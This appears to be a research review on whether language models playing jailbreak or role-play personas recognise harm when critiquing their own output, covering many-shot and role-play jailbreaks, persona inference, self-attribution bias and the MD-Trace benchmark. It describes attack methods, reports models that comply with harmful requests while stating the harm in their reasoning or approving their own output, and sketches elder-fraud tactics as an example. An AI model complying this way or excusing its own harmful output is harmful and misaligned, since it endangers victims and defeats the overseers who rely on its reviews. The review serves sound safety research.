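# Self-critique in character: does a language model in a jailbreak or role-play persona recognise its own harmful output?

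## What it means for a model to review its own output in character

Self-critique is a language model's assessment of its own output. Developers build it into chatbots and coding tools as a low-effort safeguard, and users ask for it whenever they type "are you sure?" It is harder to interpret when the model wrote the output while playing a character. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to play a ruthless swindler in a crime story, then asks the swindler how to get an elderly aunt to sign over her savings. The model answers in the swindler's voice with advice that would work on a real aunt: become the one person she relies on, keep her sister's phone calls short, and offer to handle her bank letters. The user then asks, in the same conversation, whether that advice was acceptable.

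A swindler would call a plan to rob an old woman good business, while the chatbot's default polite, helpful character would call it robbery. The model can write either verdict. The question is which one it writes, and whether a new conversation or a different reviewer would change the result.

### What the model reads

Before a chat model produces a reply, software turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who work with open models, describes the procedure. Each message has a role. The system role holds directions on how the model should act and usually comes first, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. A template joins these messages and adds marker tokens that show where each turn starts and who is speaking. The software usually ends the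 sequence with the assistant header, the markers that open the next assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without the header, some models continue the user's message instead. A developer can also use prefill, which means writing the first few words of the reply for the model to continue.

The model keeps no separate memory of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programmers who use the Claude models, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full history with every request. A feature now in beta lets Anthropic store the history for a short time, but the conversation itself stays the same. The same documentation says that earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model. This matters for experiments because a researcher can write a turn by hand, or copy one from another model,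 and the model will read it in the place where its own words normally appear.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as supplying a probability distribution for the next token given all the tokens so far, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. When the user asks about the aunt, w₁ … wₙ includes the instruction to be a swindler, the request, and a paragraph of advice in the swindler's voice, all of which affect the first word of the verdict.

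It also follows that a review of the advice is new text generated to fit what precedes it, rather than a report of an opinion the model held earlier. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has not settled on one. When the player gives up, the model generates an object that fits its previous answers, and regenerating the reply may produce a different one. Models that write out private reasoning before they answer are a partial exception, because they can note a judgement there, provided the software keeps the note in the context.

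### The Assistant, and how a user displaces it

During pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, and so learns to write many kinds of speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these speakers personas. On their account, post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in assistant turns. They distinguish the Assistant from the model, roughly as a reader distinguishes a character from the author. They readily discuss a character's beliefs and values, but are more wary of attributing beliefs and values to the underlying model. Here, words like "recognise" and "excuse" likewise describe what the model encodes and writes, and leave open whether there is any experience behind it.

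A persona can change how a model talks without changing its judgement. In an example from Hugging Face, a system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The model answers in pirate slang but correctly says that a person can't eat any. The swindler persona is different because bad values are part of the role. Models also adopt personas to different degrees. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies by whether the model fully assumes a role and never mentions being an AI, takes on some of the role's traits while still identifying as an AI, or declines the role. A model that plays the swindler but first mentions that it is a language model falls in the middle category, and one might expect its review to differ from that of a model that fully assumes the role.

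A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that uses such a role to get a harmful request past the model's training to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) describes it as a wrapper around the request, made up of a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The harmful request stays in plain view inside the wrapper. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack as M(C, x) → (T, y), where the model M receives a persona context C and a harmful request x, and returns a reasoning trace T and an answer y. In a review, the model then gives a verdict on y. In the aunt's case, C and x are still in the model's input, ahead of y, when it gives that verdict.

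Role-play instructions are one way to move a model away from its Assistant persona. Many-shot jailbreaking does this with a long series of examples in the prompt in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and further training can give the model a new character by changing its weights.

### Encoded, stated and acted on

The question "Did the model recognise the harm?" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion about this topic comes from treating them as the same.

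A model encodes recognition when its internal state, the numbers it computes as it reads, differs systematically between harmful text and comparable harmless text. Chowdhury and colleagues look for this difference by pairing each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. For the request about the aunt, the benign version would ask how to help her look after her savings. They compare the internal states at the tokens of the request and at the assistant header, where the answer starts, because harm that the model encodes while reading the request must still influence the state at the header. They call this proposed link the safety relay.

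A model states its recognition when it writes, in its answer or its reasoning trace, that the request or the advice is harmful. It acts on that recognition when it refuses or, at the review stage, withdraws or corrects what it wrote.

The swindler example shows how a model can recognise harm internally without acting on it. As the model reads the request, its internal state may represent the plan for the aunt's money as fraud. But when it reaches the header and has to continue the swindler's part, the most likely continuation is a swindler's answer. These are compatible, just as a novelist who knows that fraud is a crime can still write a fluent fraudster. If the model names the risk in its reasoning trace and complies anyway, it has stated its recognition without acting on it, a pattern that Qin and colleagues call Knowing-but-Doing. A model can also do the opposite and refuse curtly without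 saying what it is acting on.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define critique as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". They suggest that models should find it hard to criticise their own work, because a model aware of a flaw would not have produced it. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic slips but not for role-play, where the model may produce flawed text because the role calls for it. The model may then have the knowledge it needs to review the text soundly, but might not use it if the same role governs the review.

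### Five ways to ask for the verdict

The same paragraph of advice can be presented to a reviewer in several ways. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) sorts reviews by whether the reviewer sees the full history, the original prompt and the output, or only the output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) sort them by whether the output appears in an assistant turn or in a user turn of a new conversation. Neither study is about personas, but their designs combine into five settings that can be applied to the swindler.

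| Setting | What the reviewer reads | Where the advice stands | The persona instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character review | The conversation so far, then the question | Assistant turn | In force |
| Stepped-out review | The same, plus an instruction to drop the role | Assistant turn | Still there, but countermanded |
| Fresh-context review | The advice and the question, in a new conversation | User turn | Absent |
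| Pasted-transcript review | The whole conversation as quoted text, in a new conversation | User turn | Quoted |
| Separate critic | The advice or the transcript, read by another model | User turn | Absent or quoted |

One way to isolate the persona's effect is to compare the model's review in character with its review after being asked to step out of the role. The model, the transcript and the apparent author stay the same. However, the swindler's instructions and a sample of his talk remain in the context, so the model may treat stepping out as part of the role-play. If the verdict improves out of character, the role probably distorted the earlier review, but a lack of improvement doesn't rule out the role's influence.

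Stepped-out review and pasted-transcript review differ in how they present authorship. The words are almost identical, but the advice moves from the model's own turn into something a user is quoting. Khullar and colleagues distinguish authorship that the layout of the conversation implies from authorship that the prompt states outright. A researcher can vary the two separately by pasting in the transcript and telling the model that it wrote the advice. They also separate on-policy text, which the reviewing model generated, from off-policy text by someone else. These distinctions matter because of self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as one's own. This bias doesn't depend on a persona, so the swindler persona might not be the cause of a lenient verdict given in character. To find out, one would have to run the same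 review on harmful advice that the model gave without a persona.

Pasted-transcript review and fresh-context review both use the same model in a new conversation, but only the pasted transcript lets the reviewer see the surrounding context. That context can lead the reviewer to excuse harmful output as fiction, but it also contains facts needed to recognise the harm. For example, "Keep her sister's phone calls short" looks like ordinary household advice to a reviewer that doesn't know its purpose. A fresh-context reviewer that approves it may have sound judgment but too little information. An evaluation can address both problems by using Song's intermediate condition, in which the reviewer gets the prompt along with the output, and removing the persona from the prompt so that only the request remains.

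The last comparison gives the same material to the original model in a fresh context and to a separate critic model, to isolate the effect of which model does the reviewing. It matters most when the character came from training, because a new conversation removes a persona set up by a prompt but not one in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). However, the two models also differ in knowledge and strictness, and the separate critic may be better at critiquing any output, whether or not it was written in character.

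In practice, people tend to skip these steps and compare the original chat with a new one. This changes persona, authorship and context at once, so it fairly tests whether opening a new chat helps but gives little evidence of which change made the difference.

### Three ways to get the wrong verdict

If a model reviews its own plan for a fraud and replies that the advice was acceptable, the same reply could have three explanations. The model may not recognise the harm, in that nothing in its internal state marks the plan as fraud. It may recognise the harm and excuse it. Or it may be writing lines for a character who would deny having done anything wrong.

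Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have believed this, or may have known better and wanted the character to be mistaken. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Excuses for harmful output tend to leave traces in a model's text. Qin and colleagues classify these excuses using psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify harmful conduct and keep a good opinion of themselves. One possible excuse is that loyalty to the role is a duty that overrides the harm. Another is that nobody gets hurt in a story. Qin and colleagues apply the theory to patterns in text and make no claim about psychological states.

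Denial in character is harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with lying. When researchers instruct a model to deceive, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or playing a deceptive character, as an actor does before an audience that knows the lines are false. Likewise, the user who asks about the aunt may want a straight answer while the model is still answering in character.

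Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling such cases apart by the model's behaviour. When a user regenerates the reply, a model that is making things up will give widely different answers, while one with a false fact in its weights will keep repeating it. A model playing a deceiver may also repeat its answer, but its story is liable to change with the listener. Their example is a dishonest car dealer, who must lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can detect the deception.

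The five settings allow a similar test. A model that can't see the harm should approve of the advice in every setting that gives it the same facts, while one that was playing the swindler should change its verdict once it is no longer in that role. An excuse should last as long as the reviewer can see the context it depends on, so "it was only a story" could survive in a pasted transcript and disappear when the reviewer sees only the request and the advice. These expectations may not always hold, because the wording of the question can also affect the verdict. "Was that acceptable?" leaves unclear whose standards apply. A boastful swindler might reply that the advice was wicked and that it will work, which correctly describes the harm while staying in character. Asking whether the advice would hurt the aunt leaves less room for that kind of answer.

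### What depends on the answer

Khullar and colleagues point out that coding agents already review their own proposed changes, and that assistants with access to tools decide whether their own next action is safe. In such systems, the verdict often determines whether the action goes ahead. This check is useful only if the reviewer's mistakes are at least partly independent of the author's. When a persona governs both, it can produce both the bad advice and the approval of it, and the developer then learns nothing from the approval. Luo and colleagues thought self-critique might let models improve themselves with very little human intervention, but worried that this would also reduce human oversight. If a model playing a swindler approves its own output under those conditions, there may be no one else to review it.

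## Why a reviewer might inherit the character: theory and the many-shot evidence

The swindler's approval of his own advice is worth nothing, so it matters whether he is still the one speaking when the user asks for a verdict. A short argument suggests that he is:

1. The model generates a verdict as it generates any other text, from everything already in the context.
2. The context is evidence about who is speaking.
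3. The model continues with the voice and values of the speaker that this evidence favours.
4. Therefore the verdict on the swindler's advice is the swindler's.

This is the inheritance argument. Its first premise describes how chat models work. The argument also claims that a context serves as evidence about a speaker, and that the model then writes as that speaker. These two claims are theories and need support.

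### The speaker as something the model infers

One source of support is the simulator account, from the pseudonymous writer janus. On this account, a language model is a general device for continuing text, and it simulates the characters who appear in that text. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the idea to ChatGPT. Following another blogger, it describes ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Like the persona account of Marks and colleagues, this account treats the Assistant and the swindler as the same kind of thing.

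Shanahan and colleagues reach a similar view by extending their comparison with twenty questions. They suggest that a dialogue agent never commits to a single role, just as the chatbot in that game never settles on an object. Instead, a set of possible roles remains "in superposition", and the conversation narrows the set. They don't mean to imply that the model explicitly represents these roles.

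This explanation is thin. Saying that a model simulates a swindler mostly redescribes what it writes, and gives no rule for how much text it takes to displace the Assistant. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) offer something closer to a rule in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Their starting point is that pre-training documents are coherent over long stretches, so a page of recipes continues with more recipes. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. A prompt full of examples is one more document, and the model infers the concept that the examples share.

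Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, write the idea as a formula. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the possible tasks, D the text so far and σ whatever comes next. Then

p(σ | D) = Σ p(σ | Tₘ) · p(Tₘ | D), where p(Tₘ | D) is proportional to p(D | Tₘ) · ρ(Tₘ).

The prior ρ(Tₘ) is the probability the model assigns to a task before any input. The likelihood p(D | Tₘ) is the probability of the text D under that task. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities across tasks add up to one gives the posterior. The model's prediction is the average of each task's prediction, weighted by the posterior.

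If we replace "task" with "speaker" and let σ be the verdict, the formula becomes a quantitative version of the inheritance argument. It weights each possible speaker's verdict by how well that speaker explains the conversation so far. If the conversation contains an instruction to play a swindler and a paragraph of convincing swindling, a swindler explains it much better than the Assistant does. This substitution goes beyond what Xie and colleagues tested, because their small artificial dataset had no speakers in it.

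### Why the Assistant might come back

The inheritance argument leaves out the review request. When the user asks "was that advice acceptable?", that question also becomes evidence, like everything else in the context.

According to a rival argument, a request to review advice for safety itself favours the Assistant. Characters in crime stories seldom grade their own advice for safety, but users often ask chat assistants to do so, and developers train the Assistant to answer candidly. The Assistant also starts with a large advantage as the default speaker. On this view, the model drops the swindler when the user asks for a review, just as it adopted him when the user asked for a crime story, because in each case it plays the character that fits the request.

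Both arguments are compatible with the formula. They differ on how much the earlier conversation favours the character and how much the request favours the Assistant. The wording of the request should matter a good deal. "Proud of yourself, you old crook?" gives little evidence that the story is over, while a plain request for a safety review points strongly to the Assistant.

### A worked example

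The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there are only two possible speakers, the Assistant and a character who complies with harmful requests. Before any examples, the odds that the character is speaking rather than the Assistant are 1 to 1000. Each example of a harmful answer multiplies those odds by 1.05, so one example is very weak evidence. A request for review divides the odds by 100. After n examples the odds are 1.05ⁿ / 1000, and adding a review request makes them 1.05ⁿ / 100,000.

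| Harmful examples in the context | Probability of the character | Probability once the user asks for a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 64 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 128 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 192 | 92% | 10% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 73% |

Asking for a review cancels about 94 examples' worth of evidence for the character, so whether the request brings back the Assistant depends on how many examples the prompt contains. With 128 examples, the character would write about a third of the answers to a new harmful request, but the Assistant would write nearly every review. With 256 examples and the same model, the character would still write most of the reviews. A researcher who tested only 128 examples would wrongly conclude that asking for a review restores the model's judgement in general.

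The probability that the character is doing the review also differs from the probability that the review approves harmful advice, because a boastful swindler may admit the harm and self-attribution bias may make the Assistant lenient. If the character approved of the advice 90% of the time and the Assistant 5% of the time, the chance of approval after a review request would be about 5% with 128 examples, nearly all of it from the Assistant, and about 67% with 256 examples.

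A role-play jailbreak fits the same scheme, except that the evidence arrives all at once. A single sentence telling the model to play a swindler might multiply the odds by many thousands. The role could also be easier to undo, since the user can withdraw it with another instruction.

### What the many-shot experiments found

Many-shot jailbreaking is the closest real case to this example, because a researcher can add evidence that the speaker misbehaves one exchange at a time. The main study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all of which developers have long since replaced. The researchers invented the exchanges and put the target request at the end.

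They tried this with plainly harmful requests, on subjects such as deception and discrimination, and with yes-or-no questions that test for traits like psychopathy. They also tried it with harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer with an insult. In the tasks they highlight, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for every model they tested to adopt the harmful behaviour.

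The examples name no character. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a later paper on defences, describes them as showing the "assistant" persona misbehaving. So if the model infers a speaker, it infers an assistant with different values. That persona may be harder to drop than a swindler in a story, because there is no fiction to leave.

Anil and colleagues then asked how the effect grows with the number of examples, n. They measured the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which is zero when the answer is certain and rises as it becomes less likely, and found that it follows a power law:

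−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor. If α were 0.5 and K zero, quadrupling the number of examples would halve the quantity. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

When Anil and colleagues gave models growing numbers of harmless examples from ordinary question-answering and reasoning tests, performance again followed power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, notes that this would be expected if the jailbreak is a case of in-context learning, since larger models tend to be better at that too. Anil and colleagues call this only "some evidence" of a shared mechanism, which seems right, since two processes can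 follow similar curves for different reasons.

They also found that examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, whereas examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. This result bears more directly on what the model infers, because it is what we would expect if the model were inferring the speaker's character. Someone who helps with one kind of wrong may have only that vice, but someone who helps with every kind probably has no scruples in general.

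### What training changes

Post-training does not seem to make the Assistant a strong enough default to withstand any realistic number of examples. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while a model went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the usual methods of post-training. Both methods made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced α, so further examples kept raising the probability of harm at the same rate as before. Training the model specifically on harmless replies to many-shot prompts had the same result.

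Arora and colleagues found the same thing in Bayesian terms. They fitted their formula to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction tuning, as harmful examples accumulated in the prompt. Tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour, but the model still picked up that behaviour from the prompt, and with enough examples the posterior rose close to its maximum. They got similar results from small models they trained from scratch on artificial data, although one training method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed more than the prior.

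This weakens the part of the rival argument that relies on the Assistant being the default, because a default is a prior, which enough evidence will overwhelm. It doesn't affect the other part, that a review request is new evidence for the Assistant.

### Where the worked example and the power law part ways

The worked example has a threshold, unlike the power law. If the character always gives a harmful answer and the Assistant never does, the negative log-probability of harm in the worked example falls by a factor of about 3.5 as the number of examples rises from 64 to 128, and by a factor of nearly 290 as it rises from 128 to 256. A power law with K at zero gives the same factor for each doubling. The most likely reason for the difference is that the worked example treats every harmful answer as independent evidence of equal weight, whereas a reader surely learns less about the speaker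 from the two-hundredth answer in a row than from the second.

The two formulas also imply different effects for a review request. In the worked example, it cancels 94 examples, however many the prompt contains. Under a power law, a change that doubles C multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given probability of harm (by four if α is 0.5). If a review request works like that, it would be more effective against long prompts than the table suggests, so the 73% in the last row is not a forecast. Under either formula, the answer should depend on the amount of evidence on each side.

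Arora and colleagues compared how well a Bayesian law and a bare power law describe the real behaviour of seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their Bayesian law is more flexible than the worked example because it has a fitted coefficient for how much each example counts. It fitted about as well as the power law, and most of the differences between the laws they tried were not statistically significant. On small artificial models, the Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. They conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference but don't claim to have shown that language models perform it.

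Others deny that language models update their beliefs as a Bayesian would. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper about using language models in statistics, reports a finding that these models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that a Bayesian who imagines the next few observations should not expect them to move his opinion in any particular direction, since otherwise he should have moved it already. The violation matters when a model reads its own output. If the model were Bayesian, a paragraph of the swindler's talk might settle it in the role in one conversation, but its own writing would not push it towards the swindler on average. This is not guaranteed for a model that violates the property.

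Another account does not involve inference about speakers. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, which makes the model drift during a conversation roughly as further training would, and proposes countering the drift with a single fixed safety demonstration. The implication for the reviewer is much the same, because a model that has drifted is still in that state when it reviews its answer, unless something in the request reverses the drift.

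The content of the examples in a many-shot attack may hardly matter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the context affected the success of these attacks more than the content of the examples did. If so, a model might comply with a harmful request after a long prompt simply because its safety training is less effective in long contexts, and there would be no character for the reviewer to inherit.

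Length alone can't explain why Claude 2.0 answered harmless questions with insults after reading examples of insults, or why examples of discrimination failed where a varied set succeeded. It could still account for much of the plain compliance with harmful requests. If so, a review at the end of a very long conversation might go wrong for the same reason. To tell whether length or the character caused a failed review, a researcher would need to repeat the review after a harmless conversation of equal length.

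### A few words against hundreds of examples

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the prompt, and the difference in their results favours the rival argument. Without either defence, a prompt with 205 harmful examples succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, while adding a plain-language warning against being jailbroken before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

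It helps to put these figures as odds, the currency of the worked example. The refusal examples divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.3, and the warning divided them by about 77. A short statement in plain words outweighed 205 examples, which is what the rival argument needs a review request to do. (That 77 is close to the invented 100 in the worked example is luck.)

However, the warning gave the model far more help than a reviewer normally gets. It described the attack and appeared both before and after the examples, whereas a question like "Was that acceptable?" comes only afterwards and doesn't describe the attack. The figures also come from one category of request, and Anil and colleagues leave open how much such warnings would reduce a model's usefulness in ordinary conversations.

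### Text to continue and text to consult

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns some narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers first found it after fine-tuning, and later found that examples in a prompt could also produce it. A many-shot prompt of this kind both exposes the model to harmful text and gives it a pattern to continue. Recent work separates these two factors to ask which one causes the misalignment.

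Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, presented the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports to a model in two ways. In one condition, the advice appeared as demonstrations, a series of questions and answers with a space at the end for the model's next answer. In the other, it appeared as snippets from documents for the model to consult. The model then answered a question from a set of 64 broad ones, many unrelated to the advice. A separate model scored the answers, and human raters checked a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from.

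Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when it read the reckless advice as document excerpts. When it read the same advice as demonstrations, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports. In one case, a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing social support to force them to adapt. After the excerpts, it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

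Further tests showed that the invitation to continue mattered most. When the researchers presented the finance advice as a log of an assistant's replies, 3.9% of answers were misaligned. Adding an instruction to keep to the log's style and attitude raised this to 52.3%. The same instruction raised the figure for documents from zero to 68%. It had no effect with harmless advice of matching length, so neither the instruction nor the length of the text alone could explain the increases.

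The condition most relevant to self-critique placed eight harmful answers in genuine assistant turns, as the model's own earlier replies, and then asked an ordinary question. The rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0% and 4.8% in every such case, on both Gemini and Grok 4.1. An explicit instruction to continue in the same spirit raised the rate by about 45 percentage points on Gemini, and to 35% for finance and 19% for sports on Grok.

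A review request does not ask the model to continue, so this seems to support the rival argument. Role-play is less reassuring, because an instruction to play a swindler and stay in character is a standing instruction to continue, and it remains in the context when the review begins. An in-character review should therefore suffer more in a role-play conversation than after a run of bad answers alone, and telling the model to drop the role should help by cancelling that instruction. A pasted transcript may also carry some risk. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an instruction to continue worked even inside a quoted block in the user's message, producing misaligned answers in 40% to 56% of cases. When a system message marked the block as untrusted evidence, this fell to none in 105 for each variant.

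GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect, and a set of open models mostly refused or became incoherent, even after 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often, which is the reverse of what Anil and colleagues saw in 2024. A Bayesian can explain this weakening by saying that a long run of reckless answers becomes evidence of an attack, but the same theory can also explain a strengthening after the fact, so it predicted neither. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-following alone would produce most of their results, since a model that follows an instruction to imitate bad advice will give bad advice.

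### From answers to verdicts

All of these experiments measure the model's next answer. Anil and colleagues counted harmful replies to harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues counted misaligned replies to broad questions. Neither they nor the other many-shot researchers discussed here asked the model to judge what it had written. It is therefore an extrapolation to conclude that a model that complies after 256 examples will also approve of its compliance.

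A model's verdicts could plausibly deteriorate along with its refusals as harmful examples accumulate in the prompt, but one might also fail before the other. Judging a text may be easier than declining to write it, in which case verdicts would stay sound long after the model had stopped refusing. Or verdicts could fail after fewer examples than refusals do, because by the time of the review the model's own harmful answer has joined the examples. In the missing experiment, a researcher would ask the model for a verdict on the same answer after 0, 64, 128 and 256 examples, and again in a fresh context, to see whether the verdicts deteriorate at the same point as the answers.

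### What a bad verdict does to the next answer

Developers often want a model to use its verdict on an answer to write a better one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, worked out when this can succeed. In their description of self-correction, the model reads a list of triples (x, yᵢ, rᵢ), where x is the request, yᵢ is an attempted answer and rᵢ is a critic's score for that attempt, and then produces a new answer. The critic may be a person, software or the model itself.

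Real conversations are too complicated for proofs, so Wang and colleagues studied a much simpler problem in which answers are points in space and a good answer is one close to a hidden target. The model never sees the target. It sees only attempts and scores. They proved that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can have weights with which simply reading the list has the same effect as a step of training on the critic's ranking. For two attempts, where the critic prefers y₁ to y₂, their formula reduces to

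new answer = old answer + 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂).

Here η is the step size, and β₂ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the old answer is close to y₂. The answer moves in the direction from the attempt the critic rated lower to the one it rated higher.

The formula moves the revision towards whichever draft the critic prefers, whether or not the critic is right. Suppose the advice in one draft is to become the only person the aunt relies on, and in another it is to have her go over her savings with her sister and her bank. A sound critic prefers the second draft, and the revision moves towards it. If the swindler is the critic, the preference is reversed and (y₁ − y₂) changes sign, so the revision would move towards isolating the aunt and self-correction would make the advice worse.

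The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. It also takes the critic's scores as given, whereas the inheritance argument and its rival disagree about whether a character would distort those scores. But Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that the result depends on the quality of the critic. When they replaced some of the scores with random numbers in the simplified problem, errors grew considerably. In a test of social bias with Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, self-correction helped more in the categories where the model judged its own answers more accurately. They also tested a checking question against jailbreaks, though with attacks that don't depend on building up a character.

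A critic that scores at random is also less harmful than one with bad values, such as a swindler. Random mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel over many attempts, whereas a swindler errs in the same direction each time, so further rounds of review add to the damage. In Wang and colleagues' social bias test, which used no persona, the model's answers improved for up to three rounds when it was given correct critiques, but began to get worse after about one round when it relied on its own.

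## What models in character say about harm: reasoning traces and moral judgements

The case so far against using the swindler as a critic depends on the assumption that a model playing him would judge as he does. Researchers can check part of this assumption in reasoning models, because their traces sometimes include a judgement of the request.

Qin and colleagues built the MD-Trace benchmark to look for a pattern they call Knowing-but-Doing. For each request, it records what the model wrote about the harm and whether the model complied.

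### Eighty characters and four hundred requests

The benchmark uses 80 fictional characters, twenty at each of four moral levels. Paragons include Superman and Hermione Granger, and flawed-but-good characters include Iron Man and Sherlock Holmes. Egoists, such as Han Solo and Jack Sparrow, put themselves first without necessarily meaning harm, while villains, such as Voldemort and the Joker, intend harm. Software matched each character with five harmful requests from a pool of 60, giving 400 cases, and people checked that the pairings made sense.

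Qin and colleagues tested eight models under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the plain request. In the second, it also received an instruction to play the character. In the third, a helper model had rewritten the request as a scene in the character's world, with the same harmful goal. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer complied and whether it stayed in character. For the four models with visible reasoning traces, it also labelled the content of each trace.

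To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 200 samples themselves. Their labels closely matched the judge's on compliance (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) and matched 97% of the time on which excuses the traces contained. A second automated judge gave similar results on 400 cases. However, Qin and colleagues report no human agreement figure for whether the trace recognised the risk, the most important label here.

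### Good characters refuse and selfish ones comply

Without a character, Qwen3-32b complied with 58% of the requests. In the rewritten scenes, it complied 16% of the time as a paragon, 27% as a flawed-but-good character, 84% as an egoist and 86% as a villain.

Models complied more often when playing bad characters, but seven of the eight complied less often as a paragon than with no character. The exception was CoSER-8B, a model specialised for role-play, whose compliance rose from 4% to 12%. Most of these models therefore seem to take on some of the character's values, whether those are better or worse than the Assistant's. If role-play simply weakened safety training, a model playing Superman would be as easy to jailbreak as one playing the Joker.

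This suggests a test for self-critique. If a model's verdicts depend on the character it plays, as its compliance does, a model playing Superman should judge its own output more strictly than the Assistant would. Testing a virtuous character is useful because a long or confusing prompt could explain a lenient review from a villain, but not a stricter one from Superman.

Compliance rises most between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, by 57 percentage points for Qwen3-32b. The egoist Han Solo is no sadist, so a model can apparently comply even when its character doesn't want to hurt anyone. It may be enough that he ignores rules that get in his way. Llama 3.1 70B even complied more often as an egoist (76%) than as a villain (57%).

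On Qwen3-32b, the paragons' requests and the villains' requests each succeeded 60% of the time without a character, so easier requests probably don't explain why villains complied more. When the researchers swapped the two sets, paragons complied with only 18% of the villains' requests, while villains complied with 59% of either set. That 59% is well below the 86% in the main results, so the swap is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

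Even without the elaborate scene, an instruction to play the villain raised Qwen3-32b's compliance to 90%.

### What the traces say

For each trace, the judge assessed whether the model identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy, and whether it argued that it had to comply to stay faithful to the character. Qin and colleagues call the second pattern moral justification. The table gives the results for villains in the rewritten scenes. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the lowest and highest possible shares of compliant cases in which the model also stated the harm in its trace.

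| Model | Complied | Trace states the harm | Trace argues from loyalty to the role | Compliant cases that could include stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 60–77% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 57–76% |
| Qwen3-8b | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% | 38–74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% | Too few cases |

Qin and colleagues report a headline figure of 92% for successful villain jailbreaks that contain moral justification after the model has identified the harm. The average across these four models is 73.2%. GPT-OSS-20B lowers the average, since the other three models average 91.9%. Qin and colleagues don't explain where the 92% comes from, but it matches both that three-model average and Qwen3-32b's own rate.

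GPT-OSS-20B lowers the average because it rarely plays along. It scored 0.16 out of 1 for fidelity to the role, the lowest of the eight models, and it refused nearly every villain request. A model that refuses at once has nothing to excuse, so Qin and colleagues reasonably decline to count its low rate as evidence against their account. (The fidelity scores need some caution too. Qwen3-8b scores 0.39 in the main results and 0.95 on the held-out cases in a later comparison of defences, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two.)

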